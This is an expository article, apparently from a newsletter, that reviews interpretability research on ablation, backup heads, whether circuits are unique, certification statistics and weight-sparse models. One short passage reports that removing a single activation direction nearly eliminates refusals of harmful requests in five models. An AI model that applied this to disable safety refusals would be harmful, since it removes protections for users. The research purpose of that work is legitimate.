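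The shape of the response is the main evidence. A part that switched on only after damage would stay at its normal level until the core's signal was nearly gone, and then change. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the parts' contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines were typically off by 9% of the range over which a part's contribution varied. Of the 81 parts tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

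Some figures in *Conditional Co-Ablation* support this account, although Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant. They also weakened the name-movers in steps of a quarter instead of deleting them outright. The average effect of ablating a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of a threshold. Together, the backups already added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, so they were not dormant there.

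That last figure also shows that the backups as a group support the right name even in the intact model, so the word "counterweight", which suggests a part that pulls the wrong way, doesn't fully fit them. They could still have negative slopes, because a part with a baseline of 1 and a slope of −0.4 contributes 0.6 normally and 1 when the core's signal is gone.

These results don't yet show that all self-repair works like this. Most of the evidence is from one task and one position in the text, and Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose output favours or suppresses words related to truth and falsehood. The line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and because the extra test doses lay between the fitted ones, some other smooth curve might fit as well. But a smooth response across that range is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that switches on only after damage.

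On both accounts, one part's contribution depends on another's. If the dependence is permanent, researchers may not need ablation to find it, because the core's signal already varies between texts. The weights may also help reveal it. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes in with the directions that later parts read. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match did not indicate whether the slope was positive or negative, so a researcher with only this measurement could guess which parts depended on the core, but not whether they opposed or reinforced it.

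### What an ablated model shows about the intact one

Varying the dose also shows how arbitrary ordinary ablation can be. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, so the halfway point is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which more than reverses the signal. On the false statement, the same ablation is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over many texts comes closer to a dose of 0, but the dose can still be far from 0 for a particular pair of statements.

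The choice of replacement affects results for the IOI task as well. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by their separate effects, they placed a documented backup above another head 60% of the time when they set outputs to zero and 75% when they used averages. Comparing effects with and without the name-movers gave more stable results, at 94–97% across the four kinds of replacement they tried.

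How much the artificial state matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who plans to remove a behaviour from a model needs to know what the model will do without certain parts, and joint ablation measures this directly. The fall of 1.30 in the margin is good evidence that deleting the three name-movers would not be enough. But it does little to explain why the intact model outputs "Mary", because there the name-movers contribute more than four times as much as the backups.

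Experiments that keep each part within its natural range are a better guide to how the network normally runs. Ahmad and colleagues do this with doses between −1 and 1. Even then, a value taken from another statement may not fit with the rest of the computation.

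## Whether a behaviour picks out one circuit

Removing parts of a network shows what stops working without them. Researchers can also ask how few parts are enough to produce a behaviour, and whether other parts could produce it equally well. If only one small circuit could produce each behaviour, a correct description of that circuit would establish where the behaviour comes from. Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data and the assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the term to explanations of networks and ask whether the field's standards ever allow only one explanation.

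### Small networks with every explanation enumerated

They trained small networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Their XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could list and test every circuit in it. An explanation had to include both the part of the network that produces the behaviour and the algorithm that part runs. Two explanations counted as incompatible if they gave different algorithms for the same behaviour, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

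Researchers often find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. When Méloux and colleagues did this, they found many circuits that computed XOR without error, and several interpretations that fitted any given circuit. For a simpler example, suppose that neuron 1 adds the two inputs, neuron 2 has an activation of 1 only when both inputs are on, and the output is neuron 1 minus twice neuron 2. Neuron 1 then has an activation of 0, 1 or 2, and two interpretations fit the activations on every input. Neuron 1 could stand for "at least one input is on", with neuron 2 cancelling the case where both are. It could also stand for "exactly one input is on", if only an activation of 1 counts as true. In that case neuron 1 already represents the answer and neuron 2 is unnecessary.

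An intervention can distinguish these two interpretations. If both inputs are on and an experimenter holds neuron 2 at 0, the output is 2, which counts as true. Only the "at least one" interpretation predicts this. Some researchers therefore start from a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables would. This test is stricter, but Méloux and colleagues still found different algorithms that passed it perfectly in the same network, and algorithms that each passed it in several places.

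It is unclear how much this matters for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. A language model handles vastly more inputs, but it also has vastly more parts in which to find alternative explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of valid explanations in the Boolean experiments grew dramatically with the size of the network.

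### Swapping heads between two prompts

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in the IOI task, where a model must complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once. They used interchange interventions, which copy the activations of chosen parts from one run of a model into another. In the base prompt, John gives Mary a drink, so the answer is "Mary". The donor prompt is the same except that Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The team ran the base prompt but replaced some heads' outputs with those the same heads had produced at the last token of the donor prompt. The intervention succeeded if "John" then scored higher than "Mary".

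A set of heads is sufficient if swapping it succeeds on more than a chosen share of prompt pairs, here 90%. He and colleagues picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. They did this in GPT-2 Small and in five models of the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained identically except for the random seed.

| Model | Accuracy on the task | Success with the best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed | Trials to certify |
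|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 656 |

The models are almost equally accurate, but GPT-2 Small needs three heads and the others need two. That difference is not due to the seed alone, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 Small separately. The seed does make a difference at a 95% threshold, where two of the five models need three heads and the other three still need two.

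The three heads, out of 144 in the model, are all inhibition heads, and they do not complete the sentence by themselves. The set includes none of the name-movers that do the copying, but it didn't need to, because those heads were still running and received the swapped signal. The earlier heads that detect the repetition had already done so during the donor run. So the three heads are enough to carry the information about which name to avoid, as long as the rest of the model produces and uses it.

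He and colleagues also tested all 10,296 pairs among the 144 heads, and in each of the five seed models only one pair passed the 90% threshold. The smallest sufficient set was therefore unique within each model, which seems to contradict the results for Boolean functions. But asking for the smallest set that passes a sharp threshold makes a single answer more likely, since a rival pair that succeeds on 89% of prompts doesn't count. A small change in the model can also change the answer. Over the second half of training, the seed 21 model's best pair succeeded on between 93.7% and 96.3% of prompts. At a threshold of 95%, the smallest sufficient set therefore went from two heads to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

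### What it costs to certify a circuit

The last column of the table shows how many interventions it typically took to establish that the stated number of heads is enough, with at most a 5% chance of confirming a false claim. The figures range from 391 to 93,916 for claims of the same kind. He and colleagues explain the difference by imagining a network in which the claim is false but which is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. The harder it is to tell the two networks apart, the more interventions it takes to establish the claim.

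They measure this with the information distance D, which is the average evidence that one trial provides for the real network over its closest false rival. If the experimenter accepts an error rate of α, a test that is sure to confirm a true claim needs on average at least this many trials:

trials ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ D

For a claim about a set of heads, the closest rival is a network in which the best set succeeds exactly as often as the threshold requires. If the real success rate is m and the threshold is t, then:

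D = m × ln(m/t) + (1 − m) × ln((1 − m)/(1 − t))

In the seed 81 model, m is 0.975 and t is 0.9, so D is about 0.043. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3, the minimum is about 70 trials. In GPT-2 Small, m is only 0.905, so D is about 0.00014 and the minimum is roughly 20,000 trials. Both tests took about five times the minimum, partly because the experimenter doesn't know in advance which set will succeed. When m is close to t, the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap requires about four times as many trials.

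If D is zero, no amount of data is enough. He and colleagues built two networks, one whose units feed back into one another and one that is a one-way chain, that produce the same outputs for the same inputs at a chosen delay. Someone who sees only those inputs and outputs can never tell which network produced them, however many times they repeat the test. But recording from a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

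The number of trials needed also depends on the kind of claim. An experimenter can show that some set of three heads is enough by finding one that works, but showing that no pair is enough requires ruling out every pair. He et al. made both kinds of claim about seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing each claim that a set was enough, they recorded a predicted range for the number of trials it would take. They certified 220 of the 223 such claims they tested, and 89% of those 220 fell within the predicted range. The other three involved sets that succeeded on 98.0–98.1% of prompts, too close to the 98% threshold for 200,000 trials to distinguish. Ruling out every head individually in a model took roughly 700 to 2,600 trials, while ruling out every pair took between 110,000 and 330,000.

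The smallest set of heads sufficient for recalling a country's capital contained two in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions. All three versions were at least 99.9% accurate, so neither accuracy nor model size would have predicted the size of this set.

Researchers normally skip certification and estimate a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts. A study by He and colleagues shows that this is risky when there are many candidates, because the one that looks best may have scored well by chance. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, the usual method still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

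### Different circuits for the same task

A more common way to find a circuit is to start with all of a model's connections and remove the ones that seem not to matter. Makou and colleagues applied an algorithm called ACDC to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC replaces the value a connection carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, and permanently removes the connection if the output hardly changes. Each prompt was a series of unrelated words that ended by repeating the first five, and the model had to predict the word that had followed them the first time.

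The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture. Running the algorithm three times for each condition in each model produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections. If the two were the same size, each would share about 56% of its connections with the other. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, at 36.6%. A researcher who ran the algorithm once on rare words and once on common ones could easily have concluded that the model copies them in different ways.

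To test that conclusion, Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in every condition and added the ones found in only one band. The average improvement on the other conditions was 81–97% as large as the improvement on the added connections' own band, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with words from their own band. In all models except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Only 1–2% of the band-specific connections appeared in all three runs for their band, so most of them seem to result from the algorithm's choices.

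The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. Their conclusion also covers only connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, so rare and common words might still involve different features within the same head.

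These alternatives differ less fundamentally than those Méloux and colleagues found. Between 85% and 100% of the connections from previous-token heads to induction heads, which do the copying, were common to all conditions. The connections found in only one band came disproportionately from heads that attend diffusely or mostly to the start of the text. The algorithm found the same central mechanism each time, with different supporting parts around it, so a description of the mechanism would apply to all the circuits even though a list of connections would apply to only one.

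How well a circuit seems to work also depends on how the experimenter treats the rest of the network. Many studies keep all the outputs of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections. When they kept only the chosen connections, they gave the excluded ones values from a corrupted prompt that differed from the original in only five positions, so the excluded connections still supplied a lot of information about the text. When they set the excluded connections to zero instead, the accuracy of the larger models' circuits fell to near chance. A circuit with about 3% of the connections can therefore do the task only when the rest of the network has realistic activity.

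### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit could be sufficient, and even recur every time, without revealing much about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore proposes two further tests. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter across examples of the task. It is specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

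They tested five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part contributed and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons, and each time they used two methods for estimating contribution, EAP-IG and RelP.

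| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points (EAP-IG), 5.4 points (RelP) | 29.4 points (EAP-IG), 26.8 points (RelP) |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples but barely specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Removing a whole MLP block probably damages almost anything the model does, so this overlap is not surprising. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific, but different neurons matter for different examples of the same task. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like those made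 of neurons, so using features instead of neurons did not solve this inconsistency.

There were exceptions. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. For IOI, ablating the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy at all, which fits earlier evidence that attention heads perform most of the computation in that task.

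Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP blocks, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A researcher comparing circuits from different papers could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks. Unlike the exhaustive tests of heads by He and colleagues, both methods only estimate the effects of interventions, so part of the disagreement may be estimation error.

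### Every subset of twelve neurons

A 2026 essay by the company Goodfire describes a case in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer. Qwen3-32B originally answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after the removal. Removing 18 random neurons made little difference. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. He chose groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and measured all 4,096 subsets of each group, but did not test Goodfire's neurons.

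Yavuz's first experiment shows that ablation can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B had to pick a country's capital from two options, and he selected the 12 neurons that mattered most when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 lowered the right answer's margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on new ones. By the usual standards, these neurons helped the model recall capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed.

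The neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of about 2.5. Zeroing them therefore removed a nearly constant value that the model needed, but apparently no information about any particular country. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because it shows only that the chosen neurons matter more than most.

The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. Yavuz gave 12 neurons the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. This made the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", score higher than the right one for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Doing the same to randomly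 chosen neurons never had this effect.

Changing the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in the Qwen model, eight in the Llama model and seven in the Gemma model. For some other questions, one neuron was enough. Two subsets of the group with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone for 3 of the 10 questions whose answers changed in the Qwen model, 7 of 10 in the Llama model and 7 of 8 in the Gemma model.

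Such alternatives were more common when the model's answer was less certain. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. This makes sense, because a small push is enough to change an uncertain answer and many subsets can supply one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and calls the result exploratory. It still suggests that uniqueness depends on the question as well as the neurons, since a group that looks replaceable on one question can look indispensable on another.

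The groups had similar effects on rephrasings of the same question, but much weaker effects on questions about other subjects. Unlike the neurons for capitals, they were therefore tied to their content, though not completely. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin a lot, so part of the effect was disruption. The study covers at most 11 two-step questions per model, and its method of choosing neurons could miss any that matter only in combination.

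### What one sufficient circuit leaves open

These experiments support the idea that behaviour is fairly local, at least in the sense that a few parts can control it. Further evidence comes from He and colleagues, who studied five instruction-tuned models that normally refuse 65–91% of harmful requests. Deleting a single direction from the residual stream reduced refusals to at most 1.4%, and adding one made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests. If every behaviour depended evenly on thousands of parts, changing one direction, three heads or four neurons should have had little effect.

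But a few parts can control a behaviour even when other parts could also control it. Two networks may both contain a part that is sufficient for the behaviour, while only one has something that could replace that part, such as a backup head. A true description of one circuit therefore does not determine what else could produce the same behaviour.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could give up on uniqueness and ask only that explanations predict a network's behaviour or help to control it. Several circuits could then be acceptable. This weaker standard is reasonable for someone who wants to change an answer, because one sufficient set is enough. But to be sure that a behaviour is gone, a researcher needs to know that no other set can produce it. In GPT-2 Small, that would mean testing 487,344 sets of three heads,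 and far more sets of four.

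## What follows for interpretability methods

If descriptions of single parts leave the relations open, one remedy is to describe the relations too. Researchers can partly do this for attention heads in a small model. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small make 10,296 pairs, and He and colleagues tested every pair for one task in models of that size. But nobody could test all 2¹⁴⁴ subsets of those heads, and there are far more features than heads. The 30 million features that *Circuit Tracing* describes for Claude 3.5 Haiku make about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs. A computer checking a million pairs a second would need about 14 years, and groups of three or more would still be untested.

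Every workable method assumes that most relations between a network's parts are absent or too weak to matter. Researchers assume this when they prune nine-tenths of the nodes from an attribution graph, or when they examine only the largest pair terms in an attention score. The assumption may be false for a given model, so some researchers try to build models that have few relations to begin with.

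### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer entries as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once, but not how many connections run between them. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team explains that zeroing the weights is a simple way to ensure that interactions are sparse and that there are no interference weights.

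The team then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target when every node outside it was fixed at its average value. A node is a single neuron, a single entry of a head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted Python code equally well overall.

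One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer computes one number that is positive for either kind of mark and a second that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. The head's query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

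In this circuit, descriptions of the parts nearly determine where the head attends, because only one entry of the query and one entry of the key matter. The list must still include the connections, of which there are only nine, because the head would avoid quotation marks if the weight into its key had the opposite sign.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head applies a threshold to the average to detect a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list twice, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close it only once. Both predictions were right. This is better evidence of understanding than a low loss on the original task, because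 the predictions were about inputs that the team had not used to find the circuit.

Sparse models, though, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The six main channels in the bracket circuit still have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubts that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

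*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests how well individual weights can be interpreted across all the training text. A language model writes a short description of when a weight matters, and the experimenters check it on new text. The descriptions passed for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a short description that passes the test.

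### Small circuits that miss what the model does

A small circuit may also give an inaccurate picture of the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and pruned them in much the same way. He confirmed that the circuits were usually smaller than those in a dense model and looked interpretable, then checked them against the unpruned model.

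In one task, the model reads text like "when rita went to the woods" and has to continue with "she". In the full model, an attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still gets the right answer because its remaining value nodes are active on names and almost nowhere else. It therefore reproduces the behaviour without the relation between positions that the full model relied on.

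Other nodes changed their function. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit. Pruning even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, outputting "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so circuit size distinguished the two tasks, but Drori found it worrying that the nonsense task had a small circuit at all.

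His last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. He pruned only on sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first person's. He ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the opposite-gender sentences. Many of them almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

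These results count against the pruning method, but Drori says they show little about sparse training itself. He set deleted nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI's team used averages, and he thinks averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggested that the results arose because, in a large network, one can nearly always find nodes to delete whose effects cancel in just the way needed. The commenter proposed letting an adversary restore any of the discarded nodes and checking whether the circuit still works. The commenter's team came to use adversaries in a similar way when splitting up a model's weights.

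The problem also occurs with methods other than pruning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a small Boolean model that these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step circuits. The output is still correct, but the description omits the relations between the steps.

### Making an existing model sparse

Retraining a finished model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Draye and colleagues shut most of the gates between positions in GPT-2 and OLMo-7B by retraining them, and the models lost little accuracy. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo's from 2.25 to about 2.29.

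They traced how the sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Features for "large" feed directly into the prediction, and five key-query pairs (each one head attending from one position to another) account for 80% of the attribution on those connections. In the original GPT-2, reaching the same share takes more than 40 heads. All five pairs move information from "large" to the last word in parallel, so there is no chain of heads to trace. This let them examine why the heads attend to "large", and they found that features for both "opposite" and "large" strongly affect the keys.

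This makes it practical to look for the heads behind a connection, because the search took minutes per graph instead of hours. But the 80% is a share of the attribution on certain edges for one prompt, not of everything the model does with that prompt. Each of the five attention scores is still a sum over many pairs of features, because the gates reduce how many positions interact but leave the weight matrices dense. The MLP layers are also as dense as before.

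Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on the weights instead. They approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, so that each unit between them reads from a few entries and writes to a few. They did this for every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, then adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model had about the same loss as one trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, but needed less than 1% as much text. About a third of the weights remain, so it is much less sparse than OpenAI's models.

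Attention still depended on how the new units combined. In one head, ablating a single query unit shifted attention sharply towards the first token and changed one attention weight by 0.775. Yan and colleagues also found that units interact through an MLP's non-linear step even when their outputs add up exactly before it, and they warn against treating every unit as independent.

Simply deleting weights does not guarantee that fewer parts of a network take part in each behaviour, and it can have the opposite effect. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but its circuits larger. In DeiT-B, removing the smallest 70% of the weights increased the share of all nodes in a circuit by an average of 3.75 percentage points.

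### What a claim about one component should state

No method checks every relation, so readers need to know which ones the researchers checked. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how much an unstated choice can matter. They trained transformers to predict the next step in short formal proofs and asked whether a dense model and a sparse one used the same attention heads. They listed the ten highest-scoring heads in each model and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.666, or about eight heads in common.

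However, many heads had equal scores, and the procedure broke ties by the heads' numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, using the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or less than one head in common on average. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they scored parts and broke ties, what result a random baseline gives, and whether they treated queries and keys as separate nodes.

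Four further things matter for a claim about a single component. Suppose a researcher writes "head H copies names" about one head in a model with 144 heads. The table shows what a fuller claim might add. The head and the figures are invented.

| What to state | What it adds to "head H copies names" |
|---|---|
| The texts | In 2,000 sentences about one person giving something to another, H attends most to the recipient's name 91% of the time. In ordinary text, only 15% of the passages where H is most active contain names. |
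| What stayed fixed | Nothing: later heads and the normalisation were free to respond when H was missing. |
| Joint ablations | Removing H alone lowers the right name's margin by 0.1. Removing H when head J is already missing lowers it by 0.6. |
| The pairs checked | H with each of the other 143 heads. The researcher tested no larger groups and no pairs without H. |

The short claim suggests that H does nothing but copy names and that deleting it would stop the model from copying them. The longer claim supports neither idea. According to it, H helps to copy names in one kind of sentence, J can apparently do much of the same work, and a third head might too.

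The measured size of an effect can change several times over depending on what is held fixed, so a report of the effect is incomplete without that information. When Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers from GPT-2 Small, the damage was about three times as large if the backups were prevented from responding. Both results are correct, but only one includes the backups' response. Similarly, Drori got much larger circuits when he froze the normalisation at its values in the full model.

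These checks need not take much compute. Testing H against every other head takes 143 joint ablations, compared with 10,296 for all pairs. If researchers already know the main heads for a task, they can remove those first and test each of the others once, which is how Gong and colleagues ranked possible backups. Certifying the result to a fixed error rate can take far more compute, but researchers can state when this hasn't been done.

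### The case against working from the parts up

Some critics think better reporting would not fix the approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that neural networks are complex systems, with countless weak, nonlinear connections between a very large number of components. They think nobody should expect to understand an AI model by following its neurons, just as meteorologists do not predict the weather by following molecules.

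They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave things out. Such an explanation is about a paragraph long, while the weights of a large model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should have been enough. The omissions will include the unusual cases in which AI systems are most likely to be dangerous.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record, because one promising technique after another has proved unreliable. One of their examples is weaker than the newsletter version of their article suggests. That version says that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, but the version on AI Frontiers says only that its researchers had deprioritised sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across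 many neurons that correspond to something like honesty and adjusts those patterns directly.

The compression argument is a strong reason to doubt that a whole model can be explained briefly. Sparse training supports it, since the models simple enough to read are extremely inefficient. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply. The argument is weaker against explanations of single behaviours, which can leave out most of the model. Short explanations can also help find unusual cases. For example, OpenAI's team used the account of the bracket circuit to find inputs on which the model fails.

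Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that removing entire layers often changes a model's behaviour little, and infer that we learn more from how the parts are organised than from the parts in isolation. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small support that inference, but researchers discovered how those heads are organised by ablating them in combination, which is a bottom-up method. A pattern of activity, such as a direction for honesty, is also a component in the sense used here, so someone who finds one still has to say on which texts it works and what else changes with it.

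Other researchers accept some of the same premises but draw different conclusions. Kästner and Crook (2024) object that explaining an AI system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, but they see this as a reason to pursue mechanistic interpretability, because mechanistic explanations cover how the parts are organised. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree that complexity is the main obstacle, but point out that researchers can measure every weight and activation, which is seldom possible in other complex systems. They want a theory of coarse, average quantities that would complement interpretability as physics complements biology.

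Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with the critics more directly. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott say that researchers merely assume a network contains processes small enough for people to understand. Sharkey and colleagues agree that heads and neurons are poor units, but they treat this as a problem to solve. In their view, if a hypothesis about a part fails its test, researchers should improve the description or divide the network differently. But they could give this reply after any failure, so they need to say what result would count against it.

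### Does non-additivity call for different units?

We would expect ablation effects to be non-additive if the network were a complex system, but also if researchers had divided it in the wrong places. Non-additivity alone can't settle the dispute, because some non-additive systems are easy to understand. For example, the effects of an AND gate's two inputs are non-additive, but we can explain the gate completely by saying that it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

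How many interactions there are matters more than whether there are any. Ten parts have ten separate effects and 45 pairs, so if parts interact only in pairs, 55 numbers describe the effect of every joint ablation. If groups of every size interact, it takes 1,023 numbers, and each additional part roughly doubles the total.

Larger units seem useful for describing the heads that copy names in GPT-2 Small. Almost all the redundancy is between the name-movers and their backups, so two groups and one relation describe the eleven heads fairly well, at least when experimenters remove whole groups. But regrouping would not obviously help with the pairs of name-movers that Aghilar and colleagues studied, whose relation changes depending on which other heads are present.

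A reader of the newsletter made a similar case for groups of features. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius, 13 of 15 features had almost no effect when he removed them one at a time. He then grouped features that were active together, and three of the five groups had 2 to 7 times the effect of the strongest single feature. This is weaker support than it seems, since a group can have a larger effect than its strongest member just because several small effects add up. He would have needed to compare each group's effect with the sum of its members' individual effects.

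The better units might also be ones that researchers had given up on, such as MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Neurons have the advantage of belonging to the original model, though Li and Subramani found that different neurons mattered for different examples of the same task.

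Sheng and Fu test more directly whether a whole exceeds its parts. Some of their proofs needed a single rule, such as proving "p and q", while others combined rules, as in "(p and q) or r". If circuits added up, the circuit for a combined proof would contain only parts from the circuits for its separate rules. In the models that improved most on combined proofs, 16–34% of the circuit was outside the circuits for the separate rules, compared with about 5% or less in the other models. In one sparse model, deleting these extra parts reduced accuracy on the five combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, but accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%.

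Combining two rules required parts that neither rule's circuit contained, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But an ordinary extraction method found a definite set of these extra parts, and an experimenter could delete them. This fits the view of Sharkey and colleagues better than the idea of countless weak connections. The evidence linking the extra parts to improvement comes from only two training conditions, and the models had learned only short proofs.

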